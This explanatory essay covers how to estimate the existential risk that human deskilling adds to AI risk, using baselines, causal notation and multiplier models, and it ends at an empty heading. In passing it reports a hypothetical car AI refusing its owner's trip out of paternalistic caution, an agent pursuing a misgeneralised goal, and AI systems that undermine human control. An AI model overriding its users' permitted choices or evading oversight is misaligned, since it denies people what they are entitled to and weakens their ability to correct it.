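# Estimating how much societal deskilling adds to total AI existential risk

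## Deskilling, AI failure and existential risk

Deskilling is the loss of human skills, or the failure to acquire them, because AI does the work. A doctor who lets software read every scan may get worse at reading them after a few years, and a student who always has AI write code may never learn to find faults in it. Most such losses concern employers, schools and patients. They threaten human survival only if AI systems come to run things that people can no longer check or repair. A failure that skilled people would have stopped early could then spread and do lasting damage.

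The existential risk that societal deskilling adds is the difference between the total probability of an AI existential catastrophe and what that probability would be without deskilling. To use invented numbers, if the total probability is 10% and would be 8.8% without deskilling, then deskilling adds 1.2 percentage points.

There is little research that could replace the invented numbers with real ones. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. The people who build and test AI systems seem to have paid the subject little attention, although a keyword search misses papers that use other words, and much of the relevant work comes from medicine and older studies of automation.

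### Catastrophe, misalignment and risk factors

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. A pandemic that killed half the world's people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but have lost meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. A society that has not recovered by a given date may still recover later, so the length of a disaster does not by itself show that the loss is permanent.

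Total AI risk is the probability that AI brings about an existential catastrophe over a stated period. The invented 10% above is an example, though it still lacks a period. The figure covers every route, including deliberate harm by people using AI, accidents, and misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This did no harm in a game, but a similar failure could do serious harm in a power grid or a bank. Experts disagree widely about whether AI systems could plausibly escape human control with results as bad as extinction.

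A risk factor is something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one alone. The entry *Existential risk factor* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, takes the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, who measures a factor by how much lower total risk would be without it. In a race between two AI developers, for example, each may skip safety tests to be first. The race makes a fatal mistake more likely, even though it doesn't kill anyone directly.

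### Three forms of deskilling

Skills fade when people stop using them. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a slow and partial process in which someone who has a machine write every draft gradually gets worse at drafting. That person can often regain some of the skill by practising.

Other skills never form, which Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, calls never-skilling. Greengrass explains that doctors build mental pictures of how each disease presents by working out what sets one case apart from another. If an AI system does that work, the picture may not form. Greengrass suspects that the gap will be widest for ambiguous cases, where doctors lean on the system most. A second opinion is presumably also worth most in those cases. Whether a skill faded or never formed matters for recovery. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that calculators seem to do little harm to adults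 who already know arithmetic. A child who never learned arithmetic would have to learn it from the start rather than brush it up.

Greengrass adds a variant, mis-skilling, in which clinicians absorb an AI system's errors into their own reasoning. This could be worse for oversight than ignorance, because someone who has learned from an AI system will tend to miss its mistakes.

In the last form, individuals keep their skills but the institutions that used them disappear. Suppose a power company automates its control room. Some retired operators may still know how to balance the grid by hand, but the company no longer has the shifts, current manuals or training posts, and nobody has the authority to overrule the software. *AI Debris* (2026), a study of what failed AI systems leave behind, calls the result "capability debris". Organisations often assume that human capacity will return once they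 remove the system, but they may be short of skilled staff, lack the unwritten knowledge those staff carried, and trust human judgement less than before.

One form of deskilling can lead to another. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, cites research by Kunst on wages and employment in more than 160 countries, which found that technological change since the 1950s had sharply cut the number of craft jobs in manufacturing. Workers also learned the craft in those jobs, so when an institution closes, the next generation never acquires the skills its workers had.

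Deskilling can go unnoticed while the AI works. A hospital's results may improve while its doctors' unaided judgement gets worse, and Greengrass points to emerging evidence that good performance with assistance can hide poorer performance once the assistance is gone. Researchers have begun to measure such losses in medicine and a few other trades, but an organisation that looks only at its output will not see them.

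Enfeeblement is deskilling so broad that a society can no longer run or correct its own systems without AI. It would mean that the kind of loss radiologists suffer if they can no longer read scans had also happened across electricity, food supply, medicine and government, and among the people who check the AI. In the best-known image of enfeeblement, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described humans as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a society might reach that point: each decision to delegate a task looks sensible by itself, and organisations that automate turn many small personal losses into a general helplessness.

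Writers use the word "enfeeblement" in different ways. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues that Russell's reading misses the main loss, which is the capacity to care about anything and to act on it with others. Rousse counts among the skills of caring the ability to turn a vague sense that something is wrong into a concern that other people can share and act on. Somebody has to do this when an AI system starts to fail in a way no alarm detects.

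### Why lost skill usually counts as a risk factor

A town whose staff have forgotten how to run the waterworks still has clean water as long as the software works. Losing these skills causes harm when there is a fault, an attack, or a misaligned system, because someone then has to notice the failure and repair the damage.

The ability to notice failures is harder to maintain than the ability to repair them. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which classifies how joint work between people and AI breaks down, describes how operators become passive supervisors and lose the situational awareness they need to spot anomalies, challenge the AI's output, or step in effectively. Repair requires different abilities, such as restarting equipment by hand, and here the lack of teams and manuals may matter more than any one operator's forgetting.

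Andrew Critch and David Krueger included this view in an early classification of AI dangers, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). Their first tier lists five ways people might deploy a misaligned AI system that is too powerful to stop. Their second tier covers "hazardous social conditions" that make those events more likely, including development races and human enfeeblement. They define enfeeblement broadly, as people becoming physically or mentally weaker through assistance or interference from AI. They reason that weaker judgement could lead people and institutions to mismanage dangerous technology, which might make every first-tier event except deliberate deployment more likely.

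Critch and Krueger also describe a case in which an AI system that was safe enough at deployment becomes deadly without changing, because humanity becomes less able to control or survive it. They give the example of a conflict that destroys resources or coordination. Widespread loss of skill could have the same effect more slowly. If so, the result of a safety test at release can become outdated, because it depends partly on how capable the people around the system are.

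As a risk factor, deskilling adds to existential risk through AI failures that skilled people would have caught or repaired and deskilled people would not. It would add little if AI systems never failed badly, or if they failed in ways that no human, however well trained, could detect or undo. The share of failures that only skilled people would catch or repair is unclear and may shrink as AI systems exceed human understanding. Other AI systems might also do the checking and repairs, in which case lost human skill would matter less, unless the same fault disabled those systems too.

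### Could the loss itself be the catastrophe?

The account so far assumes an acute failure. Krook and, separately, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argue that humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe without one.

Krook imagines AI that is far more intelligent than people and acts in their interest. The argument rests on four assumptions. First, people have autonomy, and no reward can make up for losing it. Second, AI will become smarter than humans at a wide range of tasks. Third, people will hand over more and more decisions, until deciding for oneself means choosing a worse result. Fourth, institutions will come to prefer AI decisions and resist human ones. In one of Krook's examples, a self-driving car refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. If AI extended this kind of care to work, marriage and politics,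 it would amount to a conservatorship over the whole human race. In a legal conservatorship, a guardian makes all decisions for a person whom a court considers unfit to make them. Handing decisions to AI in this way would lead to deskilling, because people who no longer decide, reason or look after one another get worse at these things, and that would make the arrangement harder to leave.

The argument depends most on its first assumption, which is a value judgement. Someone who thinks that a long, healthy and pleasant life under wise guardians would be a fair bargain will not see this outcome as a catastrophe. The argument also needs a reason why nobody could ever end the guardianship. Krook's main example is the singer Britney Spears, whose conservatorship lasted thirteen years before a court outside the arrangement ended it. Krook infers that humanity might need a long time to regain its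 skills, which is plausible but does not show that the guardianship would be permanent.

Kulveit and colleagues come closer to giving such a reason. They think economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present for two reasons. People steer these systems openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, which is easier to overlook because it has always been true. A government that lives on taxes from wages needs a working population, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police. If AI does the work more cheaply, this dependence ends, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Competition pushes firms and governments to replace people, because those that hold back lose ground. As people lose influence in one system, they also lose it in others. For example, firms that have grown rich on AI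 can use their money to shape the law.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but almost all economic activity serves purposes they did not choose. In the harsher one, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food, land and energy because AI systems outbid them. The thesis does not require any AI system to disobey its designers, and its proponents hold that aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. They call an economy or a state "misaligned" when it has stopped serving people, a wider sense of the word than the one defined above.

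Deskilling is only a contributing factor in gradual disempowerment, since a displaced engineer may be as skilled as ever but cost more than the machine. It contributes through what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and individuals stop paying for training in work that they expect AI to take over, sometimes well before it does, and the resulting shortage of trained people speeds up the shift to AI. The risks from gradual disempowerment and deskilling therefore partly overlap, and adding them together would count some of the risk twice.

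Sienicki and Sienicki offer a test for both arguments. They write that delegation and dependence do not amount to disempowerment as long as people keep real decision rights, replacements for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss of human influence becomes existential only when the means of restoring it are gone for good. Deskilling may matter more here than either Krook or Kulveit and colleagues make explicit. The right to switch off an AI system is little use if nobody can do its job, so lost skill is one way a reversible arrangement could become permanent.

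Their way of dividing up the probability shows how the two views fit together. Let C stand for a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, E for any of the three existential endpoints, and Q for the probability of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

On the risk-factor view, deskilling raises P(C), because people stop fewer failures, and lowers Q, because they recover from fewer. Krook and Kulveit et al. are concerned mainly with the last term. Estimators may prefer to concentrate on the first part, where it is clearer what would count as evidence. But as Sienicki and Sienicki insist, leaving out the last term means assuming that it is zero, and estimators who leave it out should state that assumption.

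### What every estimate must state

An estimate must first state the period it covers, because the chance of avoiding extinction for the next thirty years differs from the chance of avoiding it altogether. The period matters even more for deskilling because skills are lost at different speeds. A person can lose a skill within a career, but a skill that nobody learns becomes scarce only as the people who still have it retire. An estimate that covers a short period may therefore miss much of the effect, even if it is right about everything else.

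An estimate of total AI existential risk must also list the outcomes it counts, and experts differ on which to include. Critch and Krueger leave out futures in which humans survive without flourishing, partly because most readers would not call them existential. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment in full. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include cases where people passively cede it, whereas Bengio and colleagues set those cases aside in their main chapter on the subject and deal with systems that actively undermine control. Two forecasters who expect exactly the same events could therefore report different totals. Some harm from deskilling also falls outside total AI risk. Critch and Krueger warn that an enfeebled humanity might handle other dangerous technologies worse, but a catastrophe from one of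 those technologies would count only if AI had brought it about.

An estimate must specify whose skills it covers, which ones, and whether they have faded, never formed, or lost the institutions that put them to use. Even a real decline in students' essay writing, for example, is poor evidence about whether engineers could restart a power grid by hand.

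## Comparing the expected world with one without deskilling

To estimate how much deskilling adds to total AI risk, an estimator has to describe a world without deskilling. Toby Ord describes a simple way to do this for any risk factor in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He imagines a button that rules out great-power war for the next century and leaves the rest of the world as it is. The contribution of great-power war is the amount by which pressing the button would reduce total existential risk. Ord thought it would reduce that risk by about a tenth. He put total existential risk over the century at one in six from all causes, not only AI, so great-power war contributes about one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points.

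That figure already allows for the chance that no such war breaks out. It covers the fear of war as well as the fighting, and that fear can do damage even in a century of peace. Ord reasoned that without the prospect of war, states would cooperate better and build fewer weapons.

Ord guessed that climate change, as a risk factor, contributes between 0.1% and 1% to existential risk. He thought this might be a little larger than the chance that climate change directly causes an existential catastrophe, which he put at about one in a thousand. The indirect effect comes mainly from strain, as governments quarrel over emissions and people work on climate change instead of other dangers.

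Ord called the climate figures very rough guesses. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes a similar warning from his book *The Precipice*, that his estimates are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". Even rough estimates can change priorities. For example, Ord argued that people who admire work on asteroids should not dismiss work on world peace, since he puts the risk from asteroids far below 1% over the century.

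He also told Wiblin and colleagues that the idea of a risk factor is dangerous, because almost every worthy cause affects existential risk somehow and people may use the idea to justify what they already wanted to do. One of his examples was better education, which might be a "security factor", the opposite of a risk factor. Anyone who cares about training has a similar motive to call deskilling an existential danger, which is a good reason to estimate the size of the effect.

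### The contribution as a formula

Let R be total AI risk in the expected world and R₀ total AI risk in the baseline world, over the same period. Then

contribution = R − R₀.

With the invented numbers, deskilling contributes 10% − 8.8% = 1.2 percentage points. R is an average over many possible futures, including some in which people lose few skills. The contribution can therefore be small if severe deskilling is unlikely, even if it would be very dangerous.

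Dividing the contribution by R gives the share of the risk that would disappear without deskilling, which is 12% with the same invented numbers. Epidemiologists use a similar ratio, the population attributable fraction. Plass, Hilderink and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, define it as the cases of a disease in the actual population minus the cases there would be without the exposure, divided by the actual cases. Ord's "tenth" is also a share, so the size of the contribution it implies depends on the total risk. If a forecaster put total AI risk at 1%, the invented 12% share would amount to only 0.12 percentage points.

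### Three worlds to compare with

"No deskilling" could describe several different worlds, whereas a century without great-power war is fairly clear. The estimate of added risk depends heavily on which world the estimator has in mind. The table compares three. All the numbers are invented, and only the 10% and the 8.8% come from the running example.

| Baseline world | What differs from the expected world | Total AI risk (invented) | Fall from 10% (invented) |
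|---|---|---|---|
| No reliance on AI | People do the work themselves | 2% | 8 points |
| Same AI, skills kept up | People can still do and check the work that AI does | 8.8% | 1.2 points |
| Most skill that could realistically be preserved | Training, practice and staffing reach the best attainable level | 9.5% | 0.5 points |

In a world with no reliance on AI, people keep their skills, but much else changes too. No misaligned system runs a power grid or a bank. Developers have fewer customers to compete for, so they may take fewer risks. People also lose the benefit of AI that spots faults they would miss. Some risk remains, since a small group could still use AI to design a weapon. The hypothetical fall of 8 points therefore combines the effect of lost skill with nearly every other effect of AI. Attributing the whole fall to deskilling would include failures that skilled people could not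 have prevented.

Comparing the expected world with one that has the same AI but where people keep their skills isolates the effect of deskilling. In both worlds, companies hand the same tasks to the same systems, with the same faults, on the same dates. But in the second, grid operators can still balance the grid by hand, doctors can still read scans, and their employers still have the teams and the authority to overrule the software. Any difference in risk must come from what these people notice, prevent or repair.

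Lost skill may itself increase reliance on AI, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. If so, a society that kept its skills would also hand over less work to AI, and an estimator who holds AI use fixed leaves that effect out. The estimator can instead let AI use vary with skill, but the result then covers exposure to AI failures as well as the ability to deal with them. Either choice is defensible if the estimator states it. The invented 8.8% was calculated with AI use held fixed.

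The third world still contains some deskilling, so comparing it with the expected world measures only the avoidable part of deskilling's contribution to the risk. This number is more useful to a government deciding what to do, but it depends on a judgement about what is realistic.

### What epidemiologists do about baselines

Health researchers have faced this choice for decades. In *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, Forouzanfar, Afshin and colleagues (2016) estimated how much death and illness 79 risk factors caused. They cite four kinds of baseline from earlier work by Murray and Lopez: the theoretical, plausible, feasible and cost-effective minimum. *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* explains the terms. A theoretical minimum is the level of exposure with the lowest risk, whether or not anyone could reach it. A plausible minimum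 is imaginable but perhaps not likely soon. A feasible minimum is one that some population has already achieved, and a cost-effective minimum accounts for the cost of reaching it.

The same study's baseline for diarrhoea was an imagined population in which everyone boils and filters drinking water, keeps it clean afterwards and washes their hands with soap when it matters, in communities where more than 75% of people have basic sanitation. A baseline for deskilling could be just as specific. For example, it could be that every grid operator has run the network without AI for a week in the past year. If the baseline were only "society keeps its skills", two estimators could not be sure they meant the same thing.

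Plass and colleagues write that researchers often underrate how much the choice of baseline matters. They describe a study of deaths from fine-particle air pollution in five Nordic countries. With the same pollution and health data, the estimate ranged from 1,800 to 18,000 deaths, depending on the function that linked exposure to mortality. Some functions counted no harm below a threshold, which matters a lot where the air is already fairly clean. Anyone estimating the risk from deskilling similarly has to ask whether losing a little skill does any harm, or whether the danger starts only when too few skilled people remain.

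*Potential health gains and health losses in eleven EU countries* offers a method for setting a realistic baseline. It gave each age and sex group the healthiest smoking, drinking and weight figures that any of the eleven countries had achieved for that group. A baseline for skill could similarly use surgeons from the health system that keeps them most practised and engineers from the best-prepared power company. Each part of that baseline would be something people have achieved. The whole may still be too optimistic, because no single country has achieved all of the best results together, and skills that survive alongside today's AI may not survive once the systems improve and people have less reason to practise.

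The study also points out that a policy can turn a smoker into a former smoker but not into someone who never smoked. Likewise, a retrained doctor may not be as good as one who never stopped practising. The estimate therefore depends on when deskilling stops in the comparison world. Forouzanfar and colleagues distinguish attributable burden, the present illness that a different past would have prevented, from avoidable burden, the future illness that a change starting now could prevent. An existential catastrophe from AI would lie entirely in the future, but some of the deskilling that contributed to it may already have happened. A baseline in which AI never eroded anyone's skills counts those past losses, so it will usually give a larger number than one in which the erosion stops today.

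### Observing low skill and changing it

Suppose the hospitals whose doctors had lost the most skill also had the worst AI failures. Heavy use of AI would produce this pattern even if skill made no difference, because doctors who use AI heavily get less practice and their hospitals have more AI systems that can fail. The gap between these hospitals and the rest is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of lost skill.

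The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), uses a notation that separates seeing a condition from bringing it about. Let E be an existential catastrophe brought about by AI within the stated period, and let D = 0 mean that there is no deskilling. P(E | D = 0) is the probability of E in those futures where deskilling happens to be absent. P(E | do(D = 0)) is the probability of E if something kept skills up in every future, including those in which people would otherwise have lost them. R₀ is the probability with the "do", so

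contribution = P(E) − P(E | do(D = 0)).

An example shows how far apart the two probabilities can be. Suppose that half of possible futures have heavy AI use and half have light use. These numbers are also invented, and they are consistent with the invented totals of 10% and 8.8%.

| AI use | Chance of deskilling (invented) | Total AI risk if skills are kept (invented) | Total AI risk with deskilling (invented) |
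|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 80% | 14.8% | 17.2% |
| Light | 20% | 2.8% | 5.2% |

Deskilling adds 2.4 points in each row and happens in half of all futures, so its contribution is 1.2 points. An observer who merely picked out the futures without deskilling would get a different answer. Only a fifth of those futures have heavy AI use, so their average risk is 0.2 × 14.8% + 0.8 × 2.8% = 5.2%. Subtracting this from 10% gives an apparent contribution of 4.8 points, four times the true figure. The other 3.6 points come from comparing a mixed set of futures with a set in which people mostly use little AI. (All of these figures are invented.)

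The correction is to compare like with like. The estimator takes the risk without deskilling at each level of AI use and weights it by how common that level is among all futures, not just among the skilled ones. If U stands for AI use,

P(E | do(D = 0)) = Σ P(E | D = 0, U = u) × P(U = u).

Here the formula gives 0.5 × 14.8% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 8.8%, the invented baseline. It works only if nothing besides AI use affects both skill and risk, and other things surely do. For instance, rich countries may adopt AI sooner and also regulate it better, in which case a simple correlation could hide part of the harm from deskilling. Heavy AI use probably makes raw correlations too high on balance, but the error could go the other way.

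A correlation also doesn't show which way the influence runs. The online discussion *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* points out that if a risk factor makes a catastrophe more probable, then learning of the catastrophe makes the factor more probable too, and that the two statements are mathematically equivalent. A reply compares this with Newton's equation relating force and acceleration, which doesn't show that pushing a sofa causes it to move. With AI, the influence could run both ways. After a bad AI failure, a hospital may have its doctors go back to reading scans themselves, and later data would show it with skilled staff and a poor record.

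A related mistake is to confuse a change in risk with a change in what people know about it. Looking back at his estimates, Ord notes that humanity lowered the risk from climate change by cutting emissions below their earlier path, while research on how strongly the climate responds to emissions showed that part of the risk had been smaller than feared. Likewise, a survey showing that engineers can still run the grid by hand would justify a lower estimate of total AI risk without making the grid safer, so the fall in the estimate would not measure how much risk deskilling adds.

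### Could the contribution be negative?

Keeping skills up also has drawbacks. If doctors stay in practice by reading one scan in five without software, patients will wait longer, and some will suffer from mistakes the software would not have made. A careful AI developer whose engineers write part of their code by hand may fall behind a reckless rival. If such drawbacks added 1.5 percentage points to total AI risk, again using invented numbers, the baseline would rise from 8.8% to 10.3%. Deskilling would then contribute minus 0.3 points, meaning that losing the skills would slightly reduce total AI risk.

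An older dispute about what can count as a cause underlies this objection. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman argued that the effect of obesity on death is not well defined, because people can lose weight through diet, exercise or other means, and each may affect lifespan differently. Similarly, a society could keep its skills through paid training, compulsory practice or limits on AI, and these would not change the risk by the same amount. On their view, researchers should estimate the effect of a particular programme rather than "the effect of deskilling".

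Pearl replies that the effect of a condition differs from the effect of the means used to change it. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air, yet it makes sense to ask how tyre pressure affects the ride. Similarly, one can ask what would happen if people had the skills, without specifying how they got them. Slower hospitals and lost ground in a race are side effects of practice, so they count against a training programme but are not part of what deskilling adds to the risk.

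This also explains why Ord could count the effort spent on climate change. People spend that effort because of climate change, so it would be available for other things if the problem vanished. The effort of maintaining skills prevents deskilling rather than resulting from it, so a button that removes deskilling does not require that effort.

I find no reason in Pearl's reply, however, to rule out a negative contribution altogether.

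Some harms come from having a skill, however it is kept up. An operator who is confident of running a plant by hand may overrule a system that was right, and that harm belongs in the baseline. Similarly, in health research, a harmful factor can prevent some harm. Plass and colleagues report figures for the European Union in which alcohol accounts for minus 2% of the burden of ischaemic heart disease, a net protective effect, although Forouzanfar and colleagues rank alcohol among the ten largest causes of lost healthy life worldwide. The safest level of a factor also need not be zero. For systolic blood pressure, it is around 120 mmHg. A society might likewise be safest if it let some skills go and kept the ones it needs for checking and repairing AI systems.

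Deskilling still seems more likely to raise existential risk than to lower it. When people mistakenly override an AI system, the damage is usually limited and others can repair it, while an existential catastrophe requires a failure that nobody stops or reverses. This argument is weaker for systems so fast or complex that human intervention mostly makes things worse.

Someone deciding whether to pay for a training programme also needs to subtract any risk the programme would add from the risk it would remove. Pearl gives a reason to estimate the effect of a condition before the effect of a programme to change it. If smoking had no effect on cancer, there would be no point in raising cigarette taxes to prevent cancer, however well they reduced smoking. Similarly, if deskilling adds nothing to total AI risk, no programme can lower that risk by preserving skills. If deskilling does add risk,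 the programme's other drawbacks, such as wages and longer waiting times, still matter to the decision, but most of them don't affect whether humanity survives.

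## Multiplier models

A multiplier model estimates how many times larger a risk is because of deskilling, then turns that ratio into percentage points. The multiplier m is a risk with deskilling divided by the same risk without it. For total AI risk,

m = R / R₀.

A multiplier of 1 means that deskilling makes no difference, and a multiplier below 1 means that it lowers the risk. Since R equals R₀ × m, subtracting the baseline gives

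contribution = R₀ × (m − 1).

The share of the risk that would vanish without deskilling becomes

share = (m − 1) / m.

If deskilling multiplies AI existential risk by 1.1, it accounts for 9% of the total risk. With a multiplier of 2 its share is 50%, and with a multiplier of 10 it is 90%. The number of percentage points deskilling adds also depends on the baseline risk. Doubling a risk of 5% adds 5 percentage points, while doubling a risk of 0.01% adds 0.01 percentage points.

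Ratios are attractive because researchers can measure some of them, even though they can't directly measure how deskilling changes the rate of existential catastrophes. For example, they can compare how often doctors miss a wrong AI diagnosis after years of relying on the software with how often doctors who kept practising diagnosis themselves miss one. It is harder to decide which risk the resulting ratio applies to.

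### One pathway and total AI risk

All the numbers in the table are invented, and each catastrophe counts in only one row. In this example, total AI risk is 10%. Of those 10 percentage points, 7.6 come from catastrophes that even well-practised people could not have prevented, and 2.4 come from failures that human skill could have stopped. Deskilling has doubled this second part from 1.2 points, because people notice and repair fewer failures.

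| Part of total AI risk | Without deskilling (invented) | With deskilling (invented) | Multiplier (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that human skill could have stopped | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2 |
| All other AI catastrophes | 7.6% | 7.6% | 1 |
| Total | 8.8% | 10% | about 1.14 |

The contribution is still 1.2 points, or 12% of the invented total. Deskilling doubles one part of the risk but raises the whole by only about 14%, because that part makes up less than a seventh of the baseline. If f is the pathway's share of the baseline risk and k is the multiplier on that pathway, the multiplier on the whole is

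m = 1 + f × (k − 1).

If deskilling doubles the risk from preventable failures, the multiplier of 2 applies only to those failures. A reader might mistakenly apply it to all AI risk, which would assume that human skill could have made a difference to every possible AI catastrophe. The share formula would then attribute half of the invented 10% risk to deskilling, which is 5 percentage points instead of 1.2.

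Doubling the 10% to 20% is also a mistake, because the invented 10% already includes the effect of deskilling. It may be less clear whether a real forecast includes it, since a forecaster who never thought about deskilling may have given a number closer to the baseline. If the invented 10% were such a number, the same overall multiplier would add about 1.4 percentage points to it.

How much an error in the multiplier matters depends on where the calculation starts. Suppose the true multiplier on the pathway were 10 instead of 2 (these numbers are also invented). An estimator who is confident that the pathway now carries 2.4 points of risk would divide by 10 to get a baseline of 0.24, and the contribution would rise from 1.2 to about 2.2 points. It could never exceed 2.4, however large the multiplier. An estimator who is instead confident of the 1.2-point baseline would multiply by 10 to get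 12 points, a contribution of 10.8. When the multiplier is very uncertain, it is therefore safer to start from the expected risk, provided there is some reason to trust the estimate of how much of it runs through the pathway.

The doubling is also an average over possible futures, and in the earlier invented example, deskilling happened in only half of them. If preventable failures carried the same 1.2% baseline risk in every future, deskilling would have to triple that risk to 3.6% where it happened for the average to reach 2.4%. If deskilling has probability q and multiplies the risk by K where it happens, the average multiplier on the pathway is 1 + q × (K − 1). A study that compares deskilled workers with practised ones measures something like K, so using its result as the average multiplier would overstate deskilling's contribution unless deskilling were certain.

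### Multiplying the odds

Plain multiplication fails when the starting probability is high enough to push the result above 100%. For example, if a fault has a 30% chance of getting past human checkers and deskilling multiplies that chance by 5, the result is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, or 150%.

The usual repair is to multiply the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 0.3 has odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Five times that is about 2.14, and turning it back into a probability gives 2.14 / 3.14, or about 0.68. In general, a starting probability p becomes

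m × p / (1 + (m − 1) × p),

which stays below 1 as long as p does.

The correction hardly matters for small risks. A fivefold increase raises a 0.3% risk to 1.5% if we multiply the probability and to 1.48% if we multiply the odds. In the invented example, doubling the odds of a 1.2% risk gives 2.37% instead of 2.4%. But a small overall risk can include steps that are individually likely, such as an unpractised crew missing an alarm, and estimates of those steps need the correction.

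In *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, the statistician Adam Howes examines whether the logarithm of the odds (log-odds) is a natural scale for extinction risk. He points out that the scale stretches out probabilities close to 0 and 1, where small differences can matter a great deal. He also quotes a warning that log-odds don't describe the world more realistically just because they are mathematically convenient.

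The choice can change the answer considerably. Suppose deskilling instead gives the fault five separate 30% chances to slip through. The chance that it gets through at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, compared with 0.68 from the odds. An estimator who doesn't know how lost skill causes the harm has no good reason to prefer either figure, and should probably report both.

With the odds correction, the 5 also multiplies the odds of failure rather than the probability. Going from 30% to 68% multiplies the probability by only about 2.3. If a study finds that the probability of an error rose fivefold, the starting probability must have been 20% or less. Applying that finding to a task with a 30% failure rate assumes that the odds ratio is the same for both tasks, which would need to be checked.

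### Human error in nuclear safety analysis

For decades, engineers who assess nuclear plants have used multipliers to estimate human error rates. SPAR-H, a method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), starts with a normal error rate of 1 in 100 for diagnosis (which includes detecting a problem and deciding what to do) and 1 in 1,000 for simple actions such as operating a switch. The analyst multiplies these rates by a number for each condition that makes the work harder or easier.

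*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) lists the multipliers for experience and training in the first version of the method, from 1995. An operator with little experience and poor training got a multiplier of 10, which raised the chance of a wrong diagnosis from 1% to 10%. An experienced operator with poor training got a multiplier of 5. With good training, an inexperienced operator had the normal error rate and an experienced one had half that rate. The 2005 manual keeps the multiplier of 10 for diagnosis when experience or training is low, but uses 3 for actions.

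These numbers did not come from studies of operators who had lost their skills. Boring and Blackman trace them to an older set of tables called THERP, which describe how stress affects skilled and novice operators. In those tables, high stress multiplies a skilled operator's errors by 5 and a novice's by 10. Under the same high stress, then, a novice makes about twice as many errors as a skilled operator. The tenfold figure includes the effect of the stress itself. Someone who used it to represent lost skill would attribute to deskilling some errors that skilled people also make in an emergency. (The factor of two matches the doubling in the invented example only by chance, and it does not make that example more realistic.)

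Other SPAR-H values depend more on judgement. The 1995 version multiplied errors by 10 when written procedures were missing, although THERP suggested only a factor of 2. The developers also chose 10 for poor teamwork. Research had not linked teamwork directly to error rates, so they reasoned that a crew that communicates badly would perform about as poorly as one without training or procedures.

A company that has let its control-room skills lapse could easily have all three problems. With the 1995 values, the combined multiplier would be 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, and the chance of a wrong diagnosis would be 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, or 1,000%. Under the 2005 manual, analysts must apply a correction when three or more conditions are worse than normal. The correction is equivalent to multiplying the odds instead of the probability, and here it gives about 91%.

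The correction gives a possible answer, but not necessarily a reliable one. Boring and Blackman warn that the effects may not multiply and that the conditions may not be independent. For example, one decision to close a training department could lead to missing manuals, inexperienced staff and poor teamwork, and each may do less additional damage once the others are present.

HEART, a method that Jerry Williams first proposed in 1985, lets the analyst say how far each condition applies. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, explain that its multipliers are maximums. Being unfamiliar with a task can make an error about 17 times as likely, time pressure about 11 times, and boredom about 1.4 times. HEART lists operator inexperience separately, with a maximum of only 3. If E is the maximum multiplier and A is the proportion of the condition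 that applies, the multiplier for that condition is

1 + A × (E − 1).

Suppose an engineer last practised a manual restart years ago, and an analyst judges that unfamiliarity applies at half strength. The multiplier is then 1 + 0.5 × 16 = 9, which would raise an invented normal error rate of 1% to 9%. The choice of condition matters at least as much as the proportion, because inexperience, even at full strength, would raise the error rate to only 3%. The formula has the same form as the average over futures, with A in place of the probability of deskilling.

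To check the evidence for these values, Bell and Williams assessed about 25,000 papers, abstracts and other sources, looking for experiments with at least ten people per condition, participants who resembled working adults, and usable counts of errors. Only 180 papers qualified. They left 32 of HEART's 38 multipliers unchanged, in some cases because new studies supported the value and in others because they had found nothing to challenge it. For distraction, the studies suggested that errors become two to four times as likely. Someone guessing might have expected a serious interruption to make errors hundreds of times as likely, so guessed multipliers can be far too high.

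Bell and Williams are more confident that the conditions matter, and about which matter most, than about the size of each effect. The methods as a whole have some independent support. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) describes a test by Kirwan and colleagues in which HEART, THERP and a third method all reached a reasonable level of accuracy, and none was clearly best. That is reassuring for nuclear plants and similar workplaces, where analysts use these methods.

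### From a control room to a society

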